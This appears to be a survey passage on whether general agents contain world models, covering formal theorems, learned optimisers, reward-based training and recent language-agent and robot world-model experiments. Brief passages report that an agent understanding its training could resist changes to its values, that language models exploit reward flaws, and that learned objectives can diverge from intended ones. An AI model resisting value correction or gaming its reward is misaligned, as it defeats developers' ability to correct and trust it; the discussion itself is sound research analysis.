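Suppose action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to find this number. The observer gives the agent the goal of taking a in s ten times and lets it choose one of two conditions for success, that s′ follows at most r times or that it follows more than r times. Each condition requires a different first action, so that action reveals the agent's choice. After that, only chance decides whether the agent succeeds, so its best choice is the more probable condition.

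| r | Chance of at most r arrivals in s′ | Chance of more than r | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than r |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than r |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most r |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

The best choice switches at r = 3, which matches the true probability of 3 out of 10. More trials give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may switch at a different r. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could choose either alternative at r = 2 and r = 3, because the worse one is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. The observer could then estimate the probability as anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

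The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, since an agent can look at its surroundings instead of predicting them. That works when the agent can correct its mistakes while acting. Here the first move commits the agent to one alternative, so it can't use what it sees later to correct that choice.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues prove that the recovered probability P̂ differs from the true probability P by at most

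|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table gives this bound for a few cases.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Bound at depth 51 | Bound at depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.0015 |

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001 reveals the probability more precisely than one that achieves nine tenths of it at depth 51.

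In the last row, the bound is larger than the probability, so the agent need not have learned that the transition can happen. If a robot's gripper jams once in a thousand movements, a very capable agent's policy could contain no information about jams. This matters for reward swapping because a new reward might penalise jams.

Few real agents are competent at every goal up to some depth, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that break this assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on recordings of random behaviour. At every depth they tried, the agents failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's error bound useless. Even so, a simplified version of the recovery method found the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. Good average performance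 was enough in this small environment, but nobody knows whether it is enough for an agent that sees images.

### Agents that need no world model

The theorem does not cover agents that optimize only for their next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy. The agent only needs to know which action is more likely to reach the target, not how much more likely. It would choose the same action whether the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.2.

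It also doesn't cover agents with one fixed goal. Artificial-life researchers have built simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that always walks right is optimal when the reward is in cell 5, but you can't learn from its behaviour what a step to the left does.

Behaviour under a single goal doesn't reveal the objective either. An agent that walks right from cell 3 may be trying to reach cell 5, or cell 1 with left and right swapped in its model. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's objective from its behaviour, usually requires a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues instead infer the environment from known goals and observed behaviour. If an agent was trained on a single objective, an outsider may be unable to separate its knowledge of the world from its objective.

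### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions. An agent may randomize its actions, provided its failure rate is below one half. At one half, the agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal and still get at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

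The bound is looser for random policies. With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, it rises from 0.105 to 0.189 at depth 51, and from 0.024 to 0.032 at depth 1,001.

The theorem also holds when the agent can't observe the full state, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes admits that this seems odd. The theorem still holds because the goals refer to the true states and the agent has unlimited time. Moving at random will eventually bring the agent back to s as often as necessary, so only its first decision matters, and it needs to know the probability to make that decision well. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the environment's true dynamics. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false. In practice, agents usually have observable goals and time limits, so the extension is less relevant to them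 than it sounds.

Cifuentes's other improvement is more useful because it greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to be good at. Each goal needs only two simple alternatives, such as "s′ follows the next time" or "s′ fails to follow four times in a row". If the agent prefers the first alternative to the second, but would prefer three failures in a row to the first, then P must lie between 0.276 and 0.318.

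### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem defines an agent as a policy that takes a goal as input, so it assumes that someone can change the goal from outside. It doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, or that an agent will keep its goal separate from its other computations. MR.Q, when given a written instruction, has the same form as the agents in the theorem, but it mixes the instruction into its value network and policy.

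The proof by Richens and colleagues also doesn't show that the information about the environment sits in a separate part of the agent. They point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A forward-backward agent, for example, has two networks that together estimate the expected future visits to every state. If these estimates were exact, a developer could get the one-step transition probabilities by solving a set of linear equations, even though no part of the agent predicts a single step.

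Zhu describes another way for the two to coexist, by treating a policy and a dynamics model as predictions from one joint distribution over actions and observations. The same network acts as a policy when it predicts the next action from the history, and as a world model when it predicts the next observation from the history and an action. Because the two predictions share weights, a developer cannot replace one and leave the other unchanged.

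Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this favours architectures with an explicit world model. The first conclusion follows if "model-free" means lacking information about the environment, but not if it means never simulating the future. An agent could meet all their assumptions and still choose each action with a single pass through a network.

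Even if a model-free agent has to learn the same information, developers need separate evidence that an explicit model makes learning more efficient before preferring one. On fixed tasks, that evidence is mixed.

Existing multitask agents are also far from satisfying the theorem's assumptions. The theorem applies to agents that succeed on new goals immediately, and neither MR.Q nor Newt does.

If developers did build such an agent, they could in principle swap rewards even if the agent had no explicit world model. They would query the agent to recover the transition probabilities, then plan for the new reward in the recovered model. Richens and colleagues propose using recovered models to check the plans of capable agents in environments that people don't understand well. But an environment with 100 states and 10 actions has 100,000 transition probabilities, and the method works through a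 list of goals to recover each one. The researchers leave a scalable version to future work.

### A storage argument for separate parts

The theorem doesn't explain why an agent would store its knowledge as a model instead of as a collection of policies. Memory could be one reason. Suppose an environment has 100 states and 10 actions, and the agent must handle K different goals.

With 100 states and 10 actions, a table of action values takes 100 × 10 = 1,000 numbers per goal. A full transition model takes 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 numbers, plus 100 per goal for the reward in each state. If each action in a state always leads to the same next state, the model needs only 1,000 numbers, one for each state and action. A table that lists only the best action in each state takes 100 numbers per goal.

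| What the agent stores | Formula | 1 goal | 2 goals | 112 goals | 1,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tables | 1,000K | 1,000 | 2,000 | 112,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Full model and rewards | 100,000 + 100K | 100,100 | 100,200 | 111,200 | 200,000 |
| Deterministic model and rewards | 1,000 + 100K | 1,100 | 1,200 | 12,200 | 101,000 |
| Best-action tables | 100K | 100 | 200 | 11,200 | 100,000 |

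The full model takes less memory than value tables when there are 112 or more goals, and the deterministic model does when there are two or more. A model therefore starts to save memory at far fewer goals in environments with regular dynamics than in unpredictable ones.

But if each goal is stored as a list of rewards, the best-action tables in the last row need less memory than either model for any number of goals. This is because listing the best action in each state takes no more room than listing the reward in each state. A model needs less memory only if goals have short descriptions. When a goal is a state to reach, one number describes it, and the deterministic model needs less memory than the tables once there are at least 11 goals. The full model needs less once there are at least 1,011. A model can also handle a goal that nobody listed in advance, whereas the tables have no entry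 for it.

The comparison leaves out several factors, chiefly the computation needed for planning. An agent with a value table compares ten numbers to choose an action. An agent with the full model must first compute the values for its current goal. At a discount of 0.9, it takes 44 passes over the states to shrink the initial error to 1% of its original size. Each pass involves 100,000 multiplications, for a total of 4.4 million for each new goal. The agent can save the result, but then it stores a value table for the current goal alongside its model, much as Dreamer keeps an actor and critic alongside its world model.

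Separate policy tables also can't share what the policies have in common. A neural network that takes the goal as an input can store many similar policies in far less space, without containing a part that predicts transitions. Storage limits therefore favor learning some compact description of the environment, but they give developers only a weak reason to build a separate model. Experience and computation usually limit developers more than memory does.

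### When an agent's memory must hold a model

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that Conant and Ashby's 1970 control theory paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", proved much less than its title claims. Under their definition, a regulator is a model if its output depends only on the state of the system. This includes a device that copies the state to its output and, as Richens and colleagues note, one that does the same thing in every state.

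Wentworth proves a more useful version, in which a regulator receives information in two rounds. After the first round it keeps a memory of what it learned. The second round tells it which of many "games" it has to play, and it then acts. The memory must be equivalent to the best possible estimate of the system's state, given the first round, under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
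- It has to keep information from the first round until it decides.
- Its memory holds as little information as possible.
- The games are varied enough that any two different estimates call for different play in at least one game.

This closely fits reward swapping if the second round consists of announcing a new reward. In the room with a door and a lamp, the regulator can discard information about the lamp if every possible reward concerns only the door, but it must keep that information if even one reward depends on the lamp. The argument is the reverse of value equivalence, under which a model built for one reward can leave out anything irrelevant to that reward. A developer who wants a complete model should therefore train on objectives that depend on many different features of the environment.

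Real agents are neither optimal nor minimal. A large network can keep information it doesn't need, and a poorly trained one can lose information it does need. The theorem also does not specify what form the memory takes. Wentworth's proof shows that the estimate and the regulator's full strategy, a list of what to do in every game, determine each other. A memory that stores the list therefore holds the same information as one that stores a model.

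*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* similarly argues that the original theorem, a weaker repair by Wentworth and the paper's own extension help to characterise an agent's behaviour, but on their own imply nothing about its internal structure.

### Learned optimisers

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce an optimiser inside a network, meaning a system that searches possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. If training produced one, the network could separate its objective from its search without a developer designing it that way.

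Their reasons resemble the storage argument. A search procedure can be a compact program that handles many situations, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Memorising a good response to each task also becomes harder as the tasks become more varied. Wentworth sees the same pattern in his own theorem, where a limit on information can force an agent to use a model, much as it can force a network to contain an optimiser.

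The main consideration against this is the computation that search needs. Search takes many steps, and a network must fit them into a fixed number of layers. If developers or training penalise slow networks, stored responses have an advantage. Search is most useful when the agent meets situations it has not practised, rather than the same ones repeatedly.

Richens and colleagues cite evidence that model-free agents learn implicit world models and may learn to plan. This suggests that search can emerge in training, but it is weak evidence that the agents' objectives can be replaced. A network trained only to push boxes onto targets could build "box on target" into every step of its search, because nothing in its training would reward it for keeping the objective in one place.

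Even if an agent learns a clearly separate objective, it might not be the one the developers chose. Suppose the lamp in the corridor always stands in cell 5 during training. An agent that searches for a route to the lamp then gets the same reward as one that searches for a route to cell 5. If a developer moves the reward to cell 1, the lamp-seeking agent will still go to the lamp. To change its behaviour without retraining it, the developer would have to find the learned objective in the network's weights and know what it represents.

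### Separate parts by design

Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, expects developers to code an agent's world model and value function as separate data structures. He thinks that human intelligence is a form of model-based reinforcement learning and that the same approach might produce artificial general intelligence. Developers would also program such an agent to plan, whereas planning may or may not emerge in a model-free agent.

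Byrnes doesn't think this makes the objective easy to control. The value function is a learned estimate built on the world model's concepts, which form a large tangle of unlabelled parts. A simple learning rule adjusts the estimate whenever the reward is higher or lower than expected. Once the agent predicts its rewards correctly, the adjustments stop, even if another explanation of the rewards would have fitted equally well. The agent then plans towards what it has learned to value, which need not be the reward.

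TD-MPC2's stale terminal value is a small example of this problem. Byrnes adds a difficulty that no current benchmark measures. An agent that understands its own training could resist changes to its values because they would interfere with what it currently values.

He prefers a design with two layers. Dozens of learned functions predict particular consequences of a plan, such as whether it will lead to eating. A simple formula, which can change with the circumstances, then combines those predictions into one score. For example, it raises the score of plans that lead to food when an animal is hungry and lowers it when the animal is overfed. This design is close to successor features and has the same limitation that a new objective can depend only on consequences the agent has learned to predict.

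Byrnes argues for keeping the world model and objective separate partly on safety grounds, comparing a goal that people can change instantly to a car's steering wheel. That could matter to developers, but it doesn't show that the separation makes an agent more capable. His claim that it does rests mainly on his reading of neuroscience. Even if the brain is built this way, that wouldn't prove that other designs can't work.

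Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went furthest in making the objective a separate component. LeCun (2022), which he calls a position paper and not a technical one, describes an architecture for autonomous agents. His 2022 slides show a perception module, a world model, an actor, a short-term memory, a cost module and a configurator. The actor searches for action sequences that the world model predicts will have a low cost.

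According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college, the cost module has an immutable intrinsic cost and a trainable critic that predicts the intrinsic cost's future values. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* treats the cost as mathematically equivalent to a reward and compares the intrinsic cost to drives such as pain and hunger. The objective is therefore separate from the world model, but its intrinsic part is deliberately not replaceable.

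Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a configurator that sets up perception, the world model, the cost and the actor for each new task. The agent can therefore change its objective, but the task can also alter the world model, so the world model and the objective are less independent than the diagram suggests. If the configurator changes the cost to one the critic has not learned, the critic's estimates will be out of date.

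The proposal did not include a test of the whole system. The closest experiments in navigation are tests of PLDM by Sobal, LeCun and colleagues. They support using a separate cost function where environments or objectives change often, but give little reason to use one where they don't.

### Does an agent pursue its reward?

All these proposals assume that changing the reward changes what the agent pursues. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this is wrong for many agents. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and is not the target that a trained agent optimises. If a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot need not represent the reward itself, let alone pursue it.

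Turner's main argument concerns model-free agents trained by policy gradient methods such as PPO, and it fits those agents well. PPO uses the reward to compute updates during training, but the finished policy does not use it. Replacing a trained PPO agent's reward function therefore doesn't change its behavior until training resumes.

Turner expects his conclusion to weaken for planners, depending on how much of an agent's decision comes from search and what the search maximises. An agent that searches exhaustively for the highest explicit reward optimises that reward, but he doesn't expect the same of a tree search that scores future positions with a trained network, as MuZero's does.

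PETS is at one end of this range because it scores its plans with a reward formula alone. TD-MPC2 and MuZero are in between because their searches depend heavily on a learned value function. Dreamer's trained actor is at the other end, with PPO's policy. A reward head in the code therefore doesn't show that the agent is pursuing what the head predicts. A developer can check by changing the head and watching the agent's next actions, which is the same kind of test used on the lever-pressing rats.

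Critics object that Turner's argument covers only a narrow class of agents. They add that language models trained by reinforcement learning exploit flaws in their rewards, which looks very much like optimising the reward. Such exploitation isn't enough to show that a model is optimising the reward, because training strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including exploits, whether or not the model represents the reward. Turner conceded part of the critics' point in 2025, writing that his original argument had overlooked pretraining, which can give a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and that training on human feedback might then strengthen those thoughts.

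## Which designs have large AI systems adopted so far?

Developers of large language agents usually keep the world model and the objective in the same weights, because they train one network first to predict text and then to earn rewards. Some robotics groups instead train a policy inside a separate video world model and use another network to score its behavior. In 2026, researchers tried replacing the learned world model with the environment's source code, which a coding agent used to write a policy directly.

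A design's adoption is weak evidence that it performs best, because cost, available data and existing software also affect developers' choices. The companies with the most capable models publish little about how they train them, so most measurements come from university groups working with small open models.

### Prediction first, rewards later

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. It uses no task reward, but much of the text describes events and their consequences, as recipes, bug reports and accounts of chess games do. Developers then train the same network with rewards from human ratings, a separate reward model or an automatic check such as a program's tests.

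Plan2Explore and Dreamer 4 both learn to predict before training on any reward. A developer who keeps the pretrained weights can start from them again with a different reward, without repeating the pretraining.

A language model has no reward head to replace. As with PPO, the reward shapes the weights during training, and the finished agent doesn't use it. Dreamer 4's world model was frozen while the policy head trained. Reward-driven training of a language model, however, usually adjusts the weights that store its knowledge, so changing the objective can also change that knowledge.

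Users can still change the task by writing a different instruction, as with Newt and MR.Q, but a new instruction doesn't undo what the agent learned from the rewards. If graders preferred confident answers, the agent may keep guessing confidently whatever it is told to do.

Pretraining also doesn't produce a world model in the narrow sense. It teaches a network to predict how a text continues, which isn't quite the same as predicting how an agent's actions will change its surroundings.

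### Training language agents to predict what follows

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, train a language model on that second kind of prediction before it trains on tasks. Their method, RWML, works as follows:

1. The model attempts the training tasks, and the researchers record each action and the observation that followed.
2. Given the history and a recorded action, the model reasons in words and then predicts the next observation.
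3. An embedding model turns the predicted and the real observation into vectors. The reward is 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise.
4. A training rule called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) makes well-rewarded answers more likely.
5. The same weights then train on a reward for completing tasks.

GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward r with the others in its group:

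A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the two good answers get A = 1.62 and the others get −0.54, so training strengthens those two and weakens the rest. If all eight earn the same reward, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text environment with household tasks, and τ²-Bench, in which the agent handles customer-service requests with software tools. For ALFWorld, they started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and for τ²-Bench, they started from the newer Qwen3-8B. The table gives success rates in per cent.

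| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Prediction, by supervised learning | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Prediction, by RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Supervised prediction, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

On ALFWorld, training on the task reward raised success far more than training on prediction. Adding RWML before task-reward training raised success by 6.9 points, and by 10.9 points on test tasks unlike those in training. The combined agent had an extra training stage, which could account for some of the gain. To test whether RWML's own effect came from exposure to the environment, Yu and colleagues gave a control model the same data and training budget but rewarded it only for correct formatting. The control reached 15.1% on ALFWorld, barely above the untrained model.

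Prediction training also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test. The score fell from 77.3 to 67.2 after supervised prediction training on ALFWorld, and to 74.9 after RWML. Training a robot's separate dynamics network could not damage unrelated knowledge in this way.

### When the predictions are wrong on purpose

Scores before and after training don't show that better prediction caused the gain. In September 2026, Che, Yan and colleagues tested whether it did by corrupting the targets or the reward (*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*). One version of Qwen2.5-7B learned to predict the true next observation. Another learned to predict real observations from unrelated steps, and a third received a reward of 0 or 1 by coin flip, regardless of what it wrote. The GRPO training was otherwise the same.

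Che and colleagues tested each agent on ALFWorld both with and without a list of the currently possible actions. They sampled 64 attempts per task and measured the average success per attempt and the share of tasks solved at least once. All figures are percentages.

| Reward in training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt, with list | Solved in 64 attempts, with list | Success per attempt, no list | Solved in 64 attempts, no list |
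|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| True next observation | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| Unrelated observation | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

With the list, the agent trained on true targets did best on a single attempt, but the agent trained on wrong observations came within 3 points. Without the list, the agent that predicted best performed worst of the three trained agents, and it was more likely than the agent trained on wrong targets to propose actions the environment couldn't execute. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, training on true targets raised prediction accuracy to 71.7%, compared with 10.1% for unrelated targets. But the agent trained on true targets solved 11.5% of tasks in 64 attempts, while the agent trained on unrelated targets solved 14.5%.

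The training seems to have changed the agents' habits more than their knowledge. On ALFWorld with the list, the untrained model spent 24.7% of its steps repeating earlier cycles of observation and action, while every agent trained with GRPO spent less than 4%. The trained agents also weighed alternative actions more often. It is unclear why a random reward would do this, since it favours no answer on average.

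The coin-flip result conflicts with the formatting control in the earlier study. Both studies used the same model on ALFWorld and got similar scores before training and with true targets, so the difference probably comes from the controls. GRPO may explain it, because if nearly every answer already has the right format, all eight answers in a group earn the same reward and the weights don't change. With coin flips, all eight rewards match in only 1 group in 128, so the weights keep changing. If so, the formatting control was too weak to show the effects of training itself.

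Che and colleagues did not follow the prediction stage with task rewards, so their audit leaves open whether RWML's 6.9 extra points depend on accurate predictions. They cite a 2025 Rubik's cube study by Gupta and colleagues that suggests accuracy matters, because models whose internal states represented the cube more accurately gained more from later GRPO training. Running the coin-flip stage and then training on task success would show how much of RWML's advantage remains. Until someone runs that test, developers trying to improve language agents have only a modest reason to teach them accurate dynamics, and neither method would put those dynamics in a separate component.

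### Video world models as practice grounds for robots

Recent robot systems often use separate networks for the policy, the world model and the judge. RAW-Dream does this, as do two systems from February 2026 that their developers tested on physical arms. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) both start from an existing vision-language-action policy and let it practise in generated video.

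| Part | World-Gymnast | VLAW |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
| World model | WorldGym, a video generator | Ctrl-World, a video generator |
| Judge | GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model | Qwen3-VL-4B, finetuned on people's labels |
| Policy training | GRPO on imagined attempts | Imitation of successful real and imagined attempts |

Dreamer 4 attaches its policy head to the world model's transformer, whereas in the two robot systems a developer could replace any of the three networks without changing the others. As in RAW-Dream, a new instruction to the judge changes the reward, but the policy needs more training to optimize the new one.

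World-Gymnast can start an imagined attempt from only a first image and an instruction. Sharma and colleagues compared it with training in SIMPLER, a conventional physics simulator, and with imitating the original policy's successful attempts in the world model. They ran each policy 50 times per task on a real robot. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Original policy | Imitating imagined successes | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the world model |
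|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Eggplant into blue sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Eggplant into yellow basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |

The policy trained in the world model did better on three of the four tasks, although it had not practised them and the SIMPLER policy had practised on digital copies of them. However, the two policies differed in both training environment and reward. In SIMPLER, the original policy rarely finished any task except closing the drawer, so a yes-or-no reward gave every attempt in a group the same score and left GRPO nothing to learn from. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit in SIMPLER.

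They also ran limited tests of new objectives. Adding four instructions about objects already in the scenes raised success on held-out tasks from 74% to 81%, but they measured this inside the world model, not on a robot. When they trained the original policy further, starting only from the test scenes' first images and instructions, it closed the real drawer in every trial, up from 62% of trials, but its performance on the other tasks generally fell. The world model had not changed, so the decline came from fitting the policy to one objective.

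### Teaching the simulator about failure

A world model trained mostly on successful demonstrations tends to show success even when the real attempt fails. Guo and colleagues measured this by taking 50 recorded clips of a robot touching objects, 30 successful and 20 failed, and replaying the same actions in the world model. After finetuning on expert demonstrations, the model showed success in 11 of the 20 failed clips. After also training on the robot's own attempts, it showed success in only 1 of them, but it missed 4 of the 30 real successes, up from 2. Even a perfect judge of success would not have caught the 11 errors, because it would be given only the generated video.

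VLAW therefore repeats a cycle. The robot makes 50 real attempts in each category of task, such as stacking blocks or wiping a whiteboard, and people label each attempt a success or failure. The world model trains on these recordings, together with a large robot dataset that keeps it from narrowing to a few tasks. It then generates 500 attempts per task, and the policy learns to imitate the real successes and the generated attempts that the judge accepts.

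Two cycles raised the success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. Guo and colleagues credit the imagined attempts with an 11.6% improvement over a policy that had the same number of real attempts but imitated only its successful ones. If both figures are percentage points, real practice accounted for about 28 of the 39 points. Imitating imagined successes had helped little in the World-Gymnast experiments, perhaps because nobody had first corrected that world model and judge with real failures, though the policies and tasks also differed.

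VLAW keeps its parts separate, but it adapts the world model and the judge to specific tasks. For a new kind of task, developers would probably have to collect real attempts and success labels again.

Companies also use world models for testing. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Google's Gemini Robotics team evaluated its policies in a simulator built on Veo, the company's video generator. They also cite a report on a world model from the robot maker 1X. These tests need something or someone to judge the results, but the world model itself doesn't need a reward. For driving, they cite Cosmos-Drive-Dreams (2025), which generates synthetic driving data. Whoever trains a driving policy on those data then chooses the objective.

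### Writing a policy from source code

If an environment is a program, an agent can read the dynamics and the reward function instead of learning them. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave environment code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-6 Astra. Codex wrote a control program, ran it, examined the failures and revised it, using at most 1,600 attempted episodes. The finished program ran without a language model and received the same observations as the reinforcement learning agents it was compared with.

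The table covers four tasks from each of four benchmarks. SMAC consists of StarCraft battles, MPE requires several simple agents to coordinate, MiniGrid tests grid navigation, and Box2D includes landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. SMAC and MiniGrid scores are success rates in per cent, and the others are average returns.

| Benchmark | Model-free agent | Codex without source code | Codex with source code |
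|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 42.7 | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| MPE | −69.7 | −36.7 | −36.5 |
| MiniGrid | 28.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Box2D | 122.4 | 195.0 | 212.4 |

Codex's scores may be slightly inflated because they come from the same validation runs that selected its final programs. When given the source code, Codex beat the model-free agent on 15 of the 16 tasks. World-model agents beat Codex on four tasks, including both versions of the walking task, where DreamerV3 kept its lead. Codex also needed much less experience. On a MiniGrid task with a locked door, it reached 80% success after 1,789 steps, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3. The difference was small for basic walking, where Codex needed 529,773 steps and PPO needed 633,333.

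Access to the source code explains little of the gain on these tasks. Codex without it still beat the model-free agent on 15 of 16. Access improved the score on eight tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. The benchmarks are public, so GPT-6 Astra's pretraining data may have included their code or published solutions. On the walking task, Codex revised a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22, and the public code for this environment includes a hand-written demonstration controller with a threshold of 0.29. Codex's first program may therefore have drawn more on that controller than on reasoning about the physics.

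Zhang and colleagues also had Codex write policies from fixed recordings, with no new interaction. The first five rows of the next table come from D4RL, where a reference expert scores about 100. BabyAI, in which an agent follows instructions in a grid, is scored by success rate, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Best average among six learning methods | Codex with source code |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D (steering through mazes) | 62.0 | 176.9 |
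| AntMaze (a four-legged body in mazes) | 63.0 | 71.7 |
| Kitchen (a robot arm with several subtasks) | 54.4 | 90.2 |
| MuJoCo (running and hopping) | 80.6 | 59.9 |
| Adroit (a robot hand) | 34.8 | 17.4 |
| BabyAI | 65.3 | 99.3 |

Codex lost on tasks that required precise continuous control of a body or hand. On BabyAI it reached 100% even without recordings. Access to source code helped most in Kitchen, where the recorded rewards don't identify which object reached its target. The code let Codex work out which recorded actions had moved which object. On the Kitchen dataset with few complete successes, it scored 96.2 with the code and 40.9 without it.

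### Changing the objective in the code

Source code separates dynamics from reward more cleanly than a neural network does, because a developer can edit the reward function without changing the physics. The program that Codex writes from that code combines the two. For one StarCraft battle, Codex wrote a rule that ranged units retreat when a melee enemy comes within 2.8 units of distance. That threshold depends on both the game's dynamics and the aim of winning, much as an actor network does, but a person can read and edit the threshold.

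The experiment that came closest to testing a new reward removed the intermediate rewards from seven tasks, leaving a reward only for the final outcome. Codex wrote new programs from the altered code. They still won at least 97% of the time on six tasks, but the win rate on the seventh, a StarCraft battle, fell from 85% to 56%. However, the goals themselves did not change, only how the code expressed them.

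Codex could also adapt to changed environments without interacting with them. Given the old program and the new environment's code, it restored 100% success on three altered MiniGrid layouts in one revision. In StarCraft, one revision was enough for a battle of similar size (94%) but failed when the size or balance of the armies changed more (14% and 0%). Zhang and colleagues did not test whether Codex could adapt in the same way to an unrelated objective, such as keeping one unit alive instead of winning. This would be easy to test because it needs only a different reward function.

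### Reasons for a design besides performance

Some of these choices follow from the kind of data developers can get. Text is plentiful, but somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt by a physical robot, so a simulator saves robot developers more work. Software agents can often practise in the real environment, so a separate world model saves less work for their developers.

The available tools also influenced some designs. Guo and colleagues had the policy imitate successes partly because π0.5 does not output the probabilities of its actions, which methods such as GRPO need. Sharma and colleagues changed OpenVLA-OFT's output layer to get those probabilities. Yu and colleagues put prediction and action into one network partly because a separate world model takes extra computation to train and run. In VisualWebArena, a benchmark of websites, an observation reward would require another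 model to turn screenshots into text, so Che and colleagues used a reward based on coin flips instead. The share of tasks the agent solved in 64 attempts rose from 34.8% to 39.8%.

Zhang and colleagues counted the steps Codex took in the environment. That count excludes the cost of running the coding agent, which they say developers should also consider. They also found that Codex needs no task-specific reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has described the training of the underlying model only in outline. If a company had trained its agents to predict observations, or had tried it and found no benefit, outsiders might never learn of it.
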